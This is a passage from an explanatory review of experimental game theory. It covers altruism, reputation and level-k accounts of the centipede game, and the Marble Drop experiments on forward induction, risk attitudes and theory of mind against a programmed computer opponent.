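4. So in equilibrium a selfish Player 2 stops at node 4 with probability 0.68, which raises Player 1's belief from 5% to exactly 1/7. A selfish Player 1 is then indifferent at node 5, and continues just often enough to make Player 2 indifferent at node 4.
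5. At node 3, Player 1 expects 35% of opponents to continue at node 4 (5% altruists and 30% selfish players). This is well above 1/7, so Player 1 continues, and so does everyone before that.

In the six-move game, the model predicts no stopping at the first three nodes, then rates of 65%, 86% and 86%. The observed rates were 1%, 6% and 21%, then 53%, 73% and 85%. In the four-move game, the model predicts 0%, 65%, 86% and 86%, against observed rates of 7%, 38%, 65% and 75%. It captures the rise in stopping as the money grows, but it rules out the early stops that occurred and predicts too much stopping soon afterwards. McKelvey and Palfrey added errors in actions and in beliefs about how common altruists are. According to Kawagoe and Takizawa, McKelvey and Palfrey estimated the share of altruists at about 5% and found both kinds of error significant.

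That estimate depends on the assumption about risk. With logarithmic utility, the threshold at each node rises from 1/7 to 1/3, and 5% altruists are no longer enough. In the four-move game, at most 15% of Player 2s could continue at node 2 and still leave Player 1 with a belief of 1/3 that the opponent is an altruist (0.05 / 0.15). Because 15% is below the threshold, Player 1 does better to stop at node 1. In the new equilibrium, 85% of first movers stop immediately. All of them would continue only if the share of altruists exceeded 1/9, or about 11%. Assuming risk neutrality therefore tends to understate how many altruists risk-averse players expect to meet.

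Altruism can explain games that end halfway only if players differ and cannot tell which type they are facing. Ho and Su show that if both players dislike inequality to the same degree and know this about each other, they either stop immediately or never stop.

### A game in which altruists have no reason to continue

Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) tested the altruism explanation in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* by keeping the players' combined payoff at $3.20 throughout. If Player 1 stops at the first node, each player gets $1.60. If Player 1 continues and Player 2 stops, Player 1 gets $1.20 and Player 2 gets $2.00. If Player 2 also continues, Player 1 can stop and get $2.30.

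Continuing at node 1 now moves 40 cents from the first player to the second, so only a first player who values the other's money above their own would continue out of kindness. A player who cares about fairness would stop, because the first split is the equal one. Betting that the opponent will continue is also less attractive. The probability of that must be at least 36% for a risk-neutral player, and 44% for one with logarithmic utility.

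More people did stop early, but many did not. Kawagoe and Takizawa report that in the first round of the six-move version, 28% of games ended at node 1 and 55% at node 2. Only about a quarter of the Player 2s who reached node 2 continued. A first mover who continued and planned to stop at node 3 could therefore expect about $1.46, less than the $1.60 from stopping at node 1. Risk aversion would have made continuing even less attractive. The first movers who continued must have been too optimistic about their opponents or chosen carelessly.

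This result led the experimenters to explain behaviour mainly by errors. In quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes, though less often when they would lose more by them, and allow for the mistakes of others. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, reanalysed the 1992 data and found that this model could account for behaviour they had previously attributed to altruism. Some players in the 1992 games may still have been altruists, and Kawagoe and Takizawa note that adding altruists to the error model improved its fit dramatically.

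### Imitating a committed type

McKelvey and Palfrey took the idea of a small share of unusual players from *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982). In a prisoners' dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In this version, both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *a* (more than 1) and the other gets *b* (negative). When the players repeat the game a known number of times, backward induction implies that they should defect in every round.

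Kreps and colleagues assume that one player, COL, thinks there is a small chance that the other, ROW, can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying COL's previous move. If a selfish ROW defects right after COL has cooperated, COL knows that ROW is selfish, and from then on both players defect and earn nothing more. If ROW keeps cooperating, COL cannot rule out tit-for-tat and has a reason to cooperate too. Defecting gains ROW at most *a*, and only once, whereas the value of keeping COL in doubt grows with the number of rounds left.

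If COL assigns probability *r* to ROW playing tit-for-tat, ROW is certain to imitate that strategy while more than (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*r*)/*r* rounds remain. This threshold is 142 rounds when *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1 and *r* = 0.05. It does not depend on the total number of rounds, so even a small *r* produces cooperation for most of a very long game. Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose and that cooperation can last much closer to the end.

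Even if COL knows that ROW is selfish, ROW will keep up the imitation as long as ROW is not sure that COL knows. COL will then gain by appearing to be fooled.

Replacing the committed type with one who has unusual preferences weakens the result. In a second model, each player thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to defecting. Cooperation until near the end is then an equilibrium, but only if both players have this doubt about each other, and there are also equilibria without lasting cooperation. A player who prefers mutual cooperation still has to expect the other to cooperate before doing so. An altruist in the 1992 centipede game doesn't need to expect cooperation, so McKelvey and Palfrey could treat altruists as people who always continue.

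### Imitating altruists or taking advantage of them

A selfish player might continue in order to convince the opponent that the player is altruistic, or only because the player believes the opponent may be altruistic. One way to separate these motives is to ask whether continuing would still benefit the player if the opponent drew no conclusions from it.

If a risk-neutral Player 1 in the four-move game thinks that 5% of opponents are altruists and the rest will always stop at node 2, continuing to the end earns 51 cents on average, against 40 cents for stopping at once. This player is only exploiting the altruists and gains nothing from seeming kind, because selfish opponents stop anyway. In the six-move game, however, a selfish Player 2 who continues at node 4 may be imitating an altruist. In the equilibrium above, that move raises Player 1's belief that Player 2 is an altruist from 5%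 to 1/7. Without that increase, Player 1 would certainly stop at node 5.

Healy measured preferences and beliefs directly, and on that basis favours exploitation as the explanation for early continuation in centipede games. He also regards the reputation theory of Kreps and colleagues as refuted in finitely repeated prisoners' dilemmas, citing Kagel and McGee (2016) and Cox and co-authors (2015). However, Andreoni and Miller tested the theory directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it predicted behaviour well.

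Accurate predictions of overall cooperation rates are fairly weak support for imitation, because players who cooperate early and defect near the end could be doing so for either of two reasons. They could be pretending to be committed types, or they could be exploiting people they believe to be cooperative while doing so is profitable. The evidence against the theory is also limited because it comes from a repeated prisoners' dilemma, which gives players many rounds to build a reputation. In the four-move centipede game, Player 2 can signal only once, at node 2.

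Ho and Su use the centipede data to object to the altruism model. In the model without errors, if the share of altruists is anywhere between 1/49 and 1/7, no player stops at node 1 of the four-move game or at the first three nodes of the six-move game. Some players stopped at each of these nodes. When Ho and Su fitted the model to the Caltech data, they estimated 5% altruists, much as McKelvey and Palfrey had, but they also had to treat 62% of outcomes as random noise.

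### Opponents who reason a limited number of steps

In level-k reasoning, a player chooses the best response to an opponent who reasons one step less. Ho and Su start this chain of reasoning with a level-0 player who always continues. They assume that such players exist only in other players' beliefs.

In a six-node centipede game, a level-1 player expects the opponent never to stop, so continues until node 6, the last chance to take the larger amount. A level-2 player expects the opponent to stop at node 6, so stops at node 5. With each further level, the first stop comes one node earlier. Because the players take turns, each player's plan changes only at every second level.

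| Level | Player 1 first stops at | Player 2 first stops at | Game ends at, if both have this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | node 6 | node 6 |
| 2 | node 5 | node 6 | node 5 |
| 3 | node 5 | node 4 | node 4 |
| 4 | node 3 | node 4 | node 3 |
| 5 | node 3 | node 2 | node 2 |
| 6 | node 1 | node 2 | node 1 |

Player 1 stops at the first node only at level 6. In the four-move game, level 4 is enough, which fits the higher rate of immediate stopping there (7% against 1%).

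In Ho and Su's model, all players can carry out backward induction, and those who choose a lower level do so because they think it suits the opponents they will meet. A player's level therefore need not reflect how well they can reason. Players revise their beliefs between games and gradually move to higher levels, so games end earlier. Ho and Su estimated that 27% of the Caltech players started at level 1, 35% at level 2, 23% at level 3 and 15% at higher levels. The last group should have stopped at the first node of the four-move game, but none of the 20 games in the first two rounds at Caltech ended there.

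If a level-0 player always continues, attitudes to risk do not affect choices, because each player in the table is certain about what the opponent will do and only compares two sure amounts. Kawagoe and Takizawa instead assume that level 0 picks at random among the possible stopping points, including never stopping, so a level-1 player faces a gamble. In the four-move game, a level-1 Player 1 with linear or logarithmic utility should never stop, while one with a relative risk aversion of 2 should stop at node 3. All of them continue at node 1, so even under this assumption the first move reveals little about risk aversion.

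Risk aversion matters at the first node when a player is unsure of the opponent's level. Suppose Player 1 in the four-move game sees a 75% chance that Player 2 will stop at node 2 and a 25% chance that Player 2 is a lower-level player who will wait until node 4. The 25% chance of continuation lies between the two thresholds, so Player 1's move depends on how risk-averse they are.

Ho and Su let players learn between games but not during one. If Player 1 continues when Player 2 expected an immediate stop, Player 2 has reason to lower their estimate of Player 1's level and continue as well. Ho and Su left out this updating partly because it would predict more continuing by second movers than the data generally show. In the altruist model, by contrast, inferences from moves within the game lead a selfish Player 1 to continue at node 5.

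## Play against a computer that makes surprising first moves

A player who moves second has some evidence about the opponent before choosing. Suppose the opponent has turned down a safe payoff that a rational player would take under backward induction. The opponent may have made a mistake, in which case their next move may still be sensible. They may instead be trying to cooperate, or rationally pursuing a larger prize later in the game. The player's interpretation affects how likely they think the opponent is to continue next time.

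In *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016) had students play Marble Drop against a computer that usually gave up a safe payoff on its first move, to see which interpretation people adopt. The 2017 Marble Drop experiment, in which the participant's payoffs were 2, 1 and 4 marbles, followed up on this study.

### Reny's game

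The central game of the first experiment, Game 1, comes from the economist Philip Reny. Player 1 moves at nodes 1 and 3, and Player 2 at nodes 2 and 4. Payoffs are in marbles, and Player 1's payoff is listed first. Game 2 is the same but with two of Player 1's payoffs swapped.

| How the game ends | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at node 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Player 2 stops at node 2 | (0 or 1, 2) | (0 or 1, 2) |
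| Player 1 stops at node 3 | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Player 2 stops at node 4 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Player 2 continues at node 4 | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |

Backward induction gives the same answer in both games. At node 4, Player 2 takes 3 marbles instead of 1, which leaves Player 1 with none. Player 1 therefore stops at node 3, so Player 2 stops at node 2, and Player 1 stops at node 1.

Reny (1992), in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, objected, much as Binmore did, that it is hard to justify expecting players to be rational in a part of the game they reach only by departing from rational play. In Game 1, Player 2 gets to move only because Player 1 has turned down 3 marbles. Under backward induction, Player 2 should still expect Player 1 to settle for 2 marbles at the next opportunity. Ghosh and colleagues call this attitude "relentlessly reborn optimism".

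The assumption is defensible, since someone who makes one mistake may well choose carefully the next time. But Player 2 could reasonably hold other beliefs, and Reny had to restrict beliefs further to reach the backward-induction outcome.

### Explaining the opponent's move

According to *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (2010), a player who uses backward induction takes the opponent's earlier choices as given and reasons only about what the opponent will do and believe from then on. A player who uses forward induction treats those earlier choices as evidence about the opponent's plan.

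In 1984, David Pearce turned this idea into a procedure called extensive-form rationalizability. Whenever a player has to move, they ask whether a rational opponent, one whose plan is a best response to some belief, however odd, could have brought the game to this point. If so, the player must believe that the opponent is rational. The player then asks whether an opponent who is rational and also believes that others are rational could have brought the game here. If so, the player must believe that as well. The questions become more demanding, and the player keeps the most demanding explanation that still fits. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, showed that the procedure is equivalent to restricting how players update their beliefs, using a series of nested hypotheses that they all share.

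At node 2 of Game 1, Player 2 would reason as follows.

1. Player 1 has continued, and so must be planning either to stop at node 3 or to continue there.
2. Stopping at node 3 brings 2 marbles, and Player 1 could have had 3 at node 1. No belief makes this plan a best response.
3. Continuing at node 3 could bring 4 marbles. If Player 1 is risk neutral and sure that Player 2 will continue at node 2, this plan makes sense as long as Player 1 sees more than a 75% chance that Player 2 will choose 1 marble over 3 at node 4. That is a strange thing to expect, but the plan is rational for someone who expects it.
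4. Player 1 cannot also believe that Player 2 is rational, because a rational Player 2 would take the 3 marbles. So the explanation in step 3 is the best available.
5. Player 2 concludes that Player 1 will continue at node 3. Player 2 therefore continues at node 2, planning to take 3 marbles at node 4.

Player 2 plans to stop at node 2 under backward induction and to continue under forward induction. Both theories still predict that Player 1 will take the 3 marbles at node 1. Under forward induction, this is because Player 1 foresees Player 2's plan and expects to get nothing by continuing twice.

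Heifetz and Perea (2015) prove in *On the outcome equivalence of backward induction and extensive form rationalizability* that the two theories always predict the same outcome in games of perfect information without relevant ties. A game has no relevant ties if, at each node, the player who moves there strictly ranks all the outcomes that can still follow. If first movers were rational, an experimenter would therefore never observe a choice for which the two theories make different predictions. A computer that continues at node 1 brings participants to a node where the predictions differ.

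In Game 2, Player 1 has turned down only 2 marbles, so stopping at node 3 for 3 marbles is a sensible plan. Player 1 can plan this and still believe that Player 2 is rational, because a rational Player 2 might continue at node 2 in the mistaken belief that Player 1 will continue at node 3. Planning to continue at node 3 makes sense only if Player 1 expects Player 2 to choose badly at node 4. The better explanation of Player 1's first move is therefore that Player 1 plans to stop at node 3, so Player 2 should stop at node 2.

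Comparing Player 2's choices in the two games helps show how Player 2 interprets Player 1's first move. A Player 2 who sees the move as a mistake stops in both games. One who sees it as an offer of cooperation, and expects further cooperation, continues in both. Only a Player 2 who thinks Player 1 is rationally pursuing a larger prize continues in Game 1 and stops in Game 2.

### The first experiment

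Fifty Bachelor's and Master's students at the University of Groningen, with little or no knowledge of game theory, played as Player 2 against the computer. After 14 practice games, they played 48 games in eight rounds of six.

Each round included Games 1 to 4. In Games 3 and 4, the participant got 4 marbles from either choice at node 4, so the choice determined only whether the computer got 1 marble or 4. The other two games, 1′ and 3′, were Games 1 and 3 without the computer's first move, so the participant moved first. The researchers changed the layout of the trapdoors from round to round so that participants would not recognise a game they had already played.

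As in the 2017 experiment, the computer played a best response to a plan it assumed the participant would follow, and participants knew this. *Studying strategies and types of players* (Ghosh and Verbrugge, 2018) reports that the computer stopped immediately in two of the eight rounds of each full game, which left each participant with six decisions at node 2. The instruction sheet added that the computer did not learn from earlier games, so participants could gain nothing by building a reputation.

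These instructions make forward induction in Game 1 easier than it would be against a person. A participant who believes them knows that the computer's first move was not a mistake. The computer could have stopped for 3 marbles, so continuing and then stopping for 2 is never its best response, whatever the participant plans. It is therefore certain to continue again, and the participant can continue and be sure of 3 marbles instead of 2, which is better at any level of risk aversion. The instructions help less in Game 2, where the computer might be responding to a plan that makes stopping at node 3 best or to one that makes continuing best.

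The first comparisons appeared to support forward induction. Of the 50 participants, 42 continued at least as often in Game 1 as in Game 2. Forward induction also requires continuing in Game 3 but allows either choice in Game 4, and 47 participants continued at least as often in Game 3 as in Game 4. Both counts include participants who continued equally often in the two games being compared.

The truncated games gave different results. Game 1′ has the same payoffs as Game 1 from the participant's first decision node onwards, but no earlier move to explain. Forward induction therefore prescribes continuing in Game 1 and stopping in Game 1′. Only two participants continued much more often in Game 1, and four did so slightly more often, while 24 continued more often in Game 1′, the opposite of the prediction. Between Games 3 and 3′, 12 participants continued more often in the full game and 17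 in the truncated one.

Participants had eight decisions in each truncated game and six in each full game. If the comparison used counts rather than proportions, a person who always continued would appear to favour continuing in the truncated game, so the figure of 24 may overstate the reversal. But this difference could not have hidden consistent forward induction, because someone who always used it would have continued six times in Game 1 and never in Game 1′.

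Ghosh and Verbrugge later picked out the 24 participants whose choices came closest to the forward-induction pattern throughout. As predicted, these participants continued more often in Game 1 than in Game 2. But even they stopped more often than they continued in Game 1, where forward induction prescribes continuing.

### A guess about the computer's appetite for risk

Ghosh and colleagues suggested that participants ignored the payoff the computer had already given up and looked ahead to its next choice. The participants might then have considered how much risk the computer would take.

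In Game 3, the computer chooses at node 3 between a sure 2 marbles and letting the participant make a final move that gives the computer either 1 or 4. In Game 4, the sure amount is 3 and the gamble is the same. If the participant is equally likely to make either final move, the gamble averages 2.5 marbles, so a risk-neutral computer would take it in Game 3 but not in Game 4. A moderately risk-averse computer would do the same, because even with logarithmic utility the gamble is worth as much as a sure 2 marbles. A participant with almost any ordinary view of the computer's risk attitude could therefore expect it to continue in Game 3 and stop in Game 4. That expectation is enough to produce the pattern that seemed to support forward induction.

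The same reasoning applies less neatly to Games 1 and 2. The computer gets 4 marbles only if the participant gives up 2 marbles at the last node, and otherwise gets nothing. If the participant were equally likely to give them up or keep them, the computer would average 2 marbles by continuing, which equals the sure payoff in Game 1 and is less than the 3 in Game 2. A participant unsure of the computer's attitude to risk should again think it more likely to continue in Game 1 than in Game 2. At the end of the experiment, some participants described the computer as weighing risks in this way.

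The researchers had exchanged two of the computer's payoffs between Games 1 and 2, which changed both what the computer gave up at node 1 and what it could secure at node 3. Forward induction and attributed risk attitude therefore predicted the same difference between the games. But attributed risk attitude cannot explain why so many people continued more often in Game 1′ than in Game 1, because the computer faces the same choice in both.

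The participants' own thresholds for continuing also varied between games. In Games 1 and 2, stopping brings 2 marbles and continuing brings 0 or 3, so a risk-neutral participant needs at least a two-in-three chance that the computer will continue. In Games 3 and 4, stopping brings 3 marbles and continuing brings 2 or 4, so an even chance is enough. These thresholds affect how to interpret a result in *How do adults reason about their opponent?* (Halder, Sharma and colleagues, 2015). In some rounds, participants had to report what they had thought the computer would most likely do next, and 37 of the 50 gave at least one answer that did not match their own move. Halder and colleagues counted these answers as wrong. But a participant who gives the computer a 60% chance of continuing in Game 1 can sensibly stop and still report that the computer will probably continue.

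### The second experiment

Ghosh and colleagues, joined by Harmen de Weerd, redesigned the payoffs and repeated the experiment with 50 participants. The new Games 1 and 2 differ only in what the computer gives up at node 1, which is 2 marbles in Game 2 and more than 3 in Game 1. In both games, the participant can then stop at (1, 2), with the computer's marbles listed first. If the participant continues, the computer can stop at (3, 1), and if it continues too, the participant chooses between (1, 4) and (6, 3) at node 4. Game 1′ is now the truncated version of both games, so a participant who ignores the computer's first move should behave the same way in all three. Games 3 and 4 differ from Games 1 and 2 only at node 4, where the participant gets 4 marbles from either choice.

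The researchers also removed all payoffs of zero, which some earlier participants had found particularly bad, and told participants to imagine a different computer opponent each time.

The researchers also changed the pay. In the first experiment, participants had received €10 plus 4 cents for every marble over all 48 games, and Ghosh and Verbrugge report that total earnings ranged only from €14.10 to €14.85. The researchers had kept the differences small because Dutch students tend to complain about unequal pay. In the second experiment, participants received €3.75 per marble in one randomly chosen game, so they could earn from €3.75 to €15. Games in which the computer stopped immediately did not count, so a marble was worth about 9 cents on average, roughly twice as much as before. The new scheme also made risk aversion more relevant, because good and bad luck largely even out when small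 amounts add up over 48 games, but not when pay depends on a single game.

To test whether thinking about the computer's next move would change behaviour, the researchers asked half the participants to predict that move before making their own choice in certain rounds. The other half answered a similar question after the game. The two groups were equally likely to continue. The data were about 18 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did (Bayes factor = 0.056).

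### A significant average and a small minority

On average, participants again behaved as forward induction predicts. In a regression that allowed for individual differences, they were more likely to stop in Game 2 than in Game 1 (p < 0.01) and in Game 4 than in Game 3 (p < 0.02).

However, few individuals showed this pattern clearly. The table counts participants whose number of stops differed by at least two between the games.

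| Comparison | Stopped more often, as predicted | Stopped less often | Little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 2 against Game 1 | 14 | 5 | 31 |
| Game 4 against Game 3 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

The two results are compatible, because a minority can shift an average. But the 14 were not necessarily all reasoning by forward induction. Someone who tossed a coin at each of the six decisions in each game would shift this far in the predicted direction 19% of the time, or nearly ten people out of 50. Coin-tossers would be just as likely to shift the other way, so the evidence for forward induction is that more people shifted in the predicted direction than in the opposite one. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 5 would occur about 6% of the time, and one as uneven as 10 to 0 about 0.2% of the time.

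In Game 1′, backward and forward induction both imply that the participant should stop, but only 13 of the 50 participants stopped in more than half of the rounds. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that participants did very little game-theoretic reasoning of either kind.

Their figures for the last node of Game 1 support this. In that game, a computer that had turned down its first payoff always continued again. Participants went on to node 4 in 181 (60%) of the 300 cases where they reached node 2. Continuing guaranteed them 4 marbles instead of 2. A participant who had worked out the computer's plan would have continued every time, however risk averse, so the 40% of decisions to stop cannot have come from forward induction.

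In Game 2, the computer always stopped at node 3, and participants always lost a marble by continuing. They saw the result after each game, so some may have learned from experience to continue in Game 1 and stop in Game 2. They would have had to connect the computer's behaviour with the amount it had given up, since nothing else differed between the games, and the changing layouts made that difficult. But those who managed it would have produced the predicted difference without considering why the computer had continued.

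The risk attitude that participants attribute to the computer might also explain the difference. A computer that turns down more than 3 marbles for a chance of 6 looks more willing to take risks than one that turns down 2. A participant who draws this conclusion would expect the computer to continue more readily in Game 1 than in Game 2. Like forward induction, this is an inference from the computer's past move, but it is about the computer's willingness to take risks and does not involve ruling out any of its plans. The new payoffs could not exclude this explanation, because forward induction also depends on the amount the computer has given up.

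Participants stopped more often in Games 1 and 2 than in Games 3 and 4, a clearer difference that had nothing to do with the first move. In Games 1 and 2, a selfish participant will never let the computer have 6 marbles, because that would leave the participant with one fewer. In Games 3 and 4, the participant would lose nothing, so the computer has more reason to continue at node 3. Forward induction prescribes continuing in both Game 1 and Game 3, so it cannot explain why people stopped more often in Game 1. Participants seem to have considered, at least to some extent, what the computer could expect from them at the end of the game.

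### What a computer opponent controls

The researchers chose a computer opponent because two people who play each other repeatedly may start to cooperate in the hope of future rewards. With a programmed opponent, every participant also faces the same situations, and the researchers know exactly what strategy the opponent follows.

Playing against a computer should also reduce concern for the other player, because nobody receives the computer's marbles. In Game 1 of the second experiment, participants at node 4, the last node, could give up 1 marble to give the computer 5 more, but they did so in only 2 of 181 cases. The same people had continued at node 2, where at worst they would lose 1 marble and the computer would gain 2. If they had continued to benefit the computer, they should have been even more willing to help it at node 4, where the same sacrifice gave it more marbles. Altruism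 towards the computer therefore explains almost none of the continuing in Game 1. Altruism is much harder to rule out in games between people, such as the 1992 centipede experiment.

In Games 3 and 4, where participants could be generous to the computer without losing anything themselves, they let it have 6 marbles 40% of the time and 1 marble 60% of the time. People who did not care how many marbles the computer got would presumably have chosen each option about half the time, so the group leaned slightly against the computer. One participant, however, wrote that giving it the smaller amount "felt wrong" even though it was a computer.

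With these frequencies, the computer gets an average of exactly 3 marbles by gambling at node 3, the same as by stopping. So even a participant who correctly predicted how others would behave at node 4 would not have known what a risk-neutral computer would do, and would have expected a risk-averse one to stop.

### What it leaves open

Participants who do not care about the computer's marbles may still believe that it is cooperating. In the second experiment, the largest combined total comes at the end of the game, and Ghosh and colleagues note that participants could have seen the computer's first move as a step towards that outcome rather than as irrational. This would be a belief about the opponent, not a preference, so the lack of generosity at node 4 does not count against it. However, this explanation conflicts with the instructions, which gave the computer's goal as getting as many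 marbles as possible for itself. It also does not explain why so many people continued in Game 1′, where the computer had not yet moved.

The new payoffs may have changed beliefs in another way. The computer's largest prize rose from 4 marbles to 6, and the researchers thought this had encouraged participants to expect it to take the risk. A risk-neutral participant's threshold in Game 1 also fell from two in three to one in three. Both changes favour continuing, so we cannot tell from the level of continuing in the second experiment whether participants were bold or expected the computer to be. The comparison between Games 1 and 2 avoids this problem because the prize of 6 and the participant's threshold are the same in both.

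Some participants may have formed no belief about the computer. Ghosh and Verbrugge built two simulations of people playing the truncated games of the first experiment. One simulated player compared its payoff from stopping with its best later payoff and ignored the computer's payoffs. The other looked only one step ahead. The first took about eight seconds to decide and the second about four. Real participants took about as long as the first and were slower in Game 1′ than in Game 3′, as the simulation predicted. The comparison used only decisions that matched the first strategy, so it shows that people who made those choices could have been looking only at their own payoffs, but not how many of them were.

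It is also unclear how far results with a computer apply to human opponents. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Hedden and Zhang in which everyone played against a computer but some participants thought they were playing a person. The two groups made similar decisions, and only about 10% of participants said afterwards that they had suspected a computer. This suggests people do not automatically reason differently about a machine.

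Participants' knowledge of the computer may matter more. Ben Meijering and colleagues used a three-decision version of Marble Drop in which the computer always played rationally and participants knew it. Ghosh and Verbrugge report that participants given step-by-step training and asked about the computer's reasoning made the backward-induction choice in more than 90% of games by the end. So people can learn to make these choices when they know how the opponent will decide, but participants who faced the surprising first moves did not know this.

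## What players say about risk and about the opponent

The choices in the second Marble Drop experiment did not show whether participants who continued liked risk themselves, expected the computer to take a risk, or had some other reason, so Ghosh and colleagues also asked them. After the 48 games, each participant looked at a picture of Game 4, wrote down which trapdoor the player would open at each of the four nodes, and gave a reason for each choice.

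In this game, the participant gets 2 marbles by stopping at the first decision node. A participant who continues gets 1 marble if the computer then stops and 4 if it does not.

Participant A7 chose to continue because "the chance that C opens left is big enough", where C is the computer's second move. Participant B0 also thought the chances of getting 4 marbles were good, but added that "there is the risk of having only one ball".

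### From answers to labels

The researchers labelled each participant's answers in three ways. They recorded the attitude to risk that the participant showed and the one the participant attributed to the computer, how explicitly the participant reasoned about the computer's thinking, and whether the participant was cooperative, competitive or neither.

They labelled 40 of the 50 participants as risk-takers, and 39 as describing the computer as a risk-taker. They labelled risk aversion separately, so one person could receive both labels. Ten participants were labelled risk-averse, and 23 described the computer as risk-averse, including 12 who also described it as a risk-taker.

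B0, one of the 12, expected the computer to turn down 2 marbles at the start in the hope of 3 or 6, but later to take a sure 3 because a gamble on 1 or 6 was "a high risk". These expectations are consistent, since a moderately cautious player accepts some gambles and refuses others. But B0 continued even though this forecast was a reason to stop. If the computer takes the sure 3, a participant who has continued gets 1 marble, not 4.

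Ghosh and colleagues concluded that many participants never started reasoning by forward induction because they didn't think the computer's first move needed explaining. These participants thought the computer was taking a chance on a larger payoff.

### Three patterns of play

To compare the answers with behaviour, the researchers sorted participants by their choices using latent class analysis, which identifies groups of people who choose in similar ways without needing the groups to be defined beforehand. For a given number of groups, it estimates how common each one is and how likely its members are to make each choice. Three groups scored best on a statistical criterion that balances fit against complexity.

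The analysis used only Games 3 and 4, because last-node choices hardly varied in Game 1 and play never reached that node in Game 2. At the last node, participants receive 4 marbles either way, but stopping leaves the computer with 1 marble and continuing gives it 6.

| First decision node | Last node | Estimated share | Participants assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Stop (computer gets 1) | 46% | 22 |
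| Continue | Continue (computer gets 6) | 34% | 19 |
| Stop | Stop (computer gets 1) | 20% | 9 |

The entries describe tendencies, and few people made the same choice every time. The shares don't match the head counts exactly because the method gives each person a probability of belonging to each group.

The labels matched these groups well. Of the 41 participants who tended to continue at their first decision node, 37 had the risk-taker label, though chance alone would have produced about 33, because 80% of all participants had this label. The nine who tended to stop provide stronger evidence, since seven of them had the risk-averse label, compared with only three of the 41 who tended to continue.

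The attitude that participants attributed to the computer matched their behaviour about as well. Again, 37 of the 41 continuers saw the computer as a risk-taker, which leaves only two of the nine stoppers who did. (Ghosh and colleagues report that four of the nine saw it as risk-averse, but their table of individual labels implies at least seven.)

Participants whose answers were labelled cooperative tended to be generous at the last node. Of the 19 participants who tended to give the computer 6 marbles, 15 were labelled cooperative, compared with 5 of the other 31. Competitive answers were not clearly associated with either of the remaining groups. The largest group continued at the first decision node and then left the computer with the smaller amount, so generosity was not necessary for continuing there.

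### Why the match proves less than it seems

The coders considered both the moves participants wrote down and their reasons. Someone who usually continued in Game 4 would probably say so when shown a picture of it, which would give the coder grounds for the risk-taker label. To that extent, the match between labels and behaviour shows only that people described their own play accurately. The labels for the computer have the same weakness. In 16 cases the researchers found no explicit reasoning about the computer's thinking, yet they labelled 13 of these participants as attributing risk-taking to it, probably based on the moves that participants predicted for the computer.

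Participants' own attitude to risk and the attitude they attribute to the computer are different explanations for continuing, but the same participants tended to have both labels. The counts for each label are below.

| | Saw the computer as a risk-taker | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled a risk-taker | 37 | 3 |
| Not labelled a risk-taker | 2 | 8 |

Only five people could help show which attitude mattered. We would expect this overlap if participants assumed that the computer shared their attitude to risk. Their moves could then reflect what they expected of the computer rather than how they felt about the gamble. The overlap could also come from the coding, if the coders tended to interpret all of a person's answers in the same way.

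The labels also mix a taste for risk with optimism. The coders counted A7's remark that the chance was "big enough" as risk-taking, although it concerns a probability. With payoffs of 2, 1 and 4 marbles, a participant with logarithmic utility, who is risk-averse by the standard definition, should continue if they think the computer is more than 50% likely to do so. If they put the chance at 60% and continue, they may well call this taking a chance. A risk-neutral player would stop if they thought the computer had less than a one-in-three chance of continuing, so continuing with that belief would be evidence of a taste for risk. The questionnaire did not ask for probabilities.

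Participants wrote their explanations after dozens of games in which they had seen how each choice turned out, so they may have described what they had learned rather than what they first thought. Earlier questions may also have influenced their answers. Participants who had sometimes predicted the computer's next move before choosing played much like those who answered a similar question after the game. But 14 of the 25 people who answered afterwards had the cooperative label, compared with 6 of the 25 who predicted beforehand. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time, so this one may be due to chance. If the difference is real, the explanations were easier to influence than the choices.

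### Reasoning about what the opponent thinks

Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend theory of mind. The order of this reasoning is the number of mental states nested in it. A participant who considers only the marbles uses zero-order reasoning. "The computer wants 6 marbles" is first-order, and "the computer thinks that I will keep the 4 marbles" is second-order.

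In the second Marble Drop experiment, 34 of the 50 participants reasoned explicitly about the computer's thinking, 28 of them at the first order and 6 at the second. Ghosh and Verbrugge found deeper reasoning in the first experiment, where 27 of the 48 participants they could classify gave first-order answers and 16 gave second-order ones. But that experiment ended by asking participants directly how they had thought the computer would move, which invites comments about its thinking. The coding rule was also generous, because it counted an answer as at least first-order if it attributed a mental state to the computer, and "take a risk" was one of the qualifying verbs.

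Deeper reasoners took longer to make their first decision and earned slightly more. The second-order group averaged €14.58, compared with €14.46 for the zero-order group, which had only five members. At 4 cents a marble, the difference is three marbles over 48 games.

Depth of reasoning did not predict how people played. Of the 16 second-order participants, eight were among those whose choices came closest to forward induction, and seven were in the group whose choices Ghosh and Verbrugge described as random. These two sets of participants differed more in what they said about risk. Four of the eight mentioned risk aversion, whether their own, the computer's, or the computer's view of theirs. Only one of the seven did, while two others mentioned a liking for risk and three mentioned trust or competition. Some apparently random players may therefore have had a consistent idea of the computer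 that did not fit the theory, but the numbers are too small to establish this.

### Thinking aloud during the game

Recording what people say while they are still deciding reduces the problem of hindsight. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016), in *Exploring cooperation and competition in the Centipede game through verbal protocol analysis*, did this with 12 students and staff at the University of Leicester, who played ten rounds in six fixed pairs, with partners in different buildings. The researchers had them practise thinking aloud on a puzzle, then asked them to say everything that passed through their heads as they played, without trying to explain anything to anyone. Krockow and colleagues cite a review which found that thinking aloud under general instructions like these slows people down but does not otherwise change how they perform.

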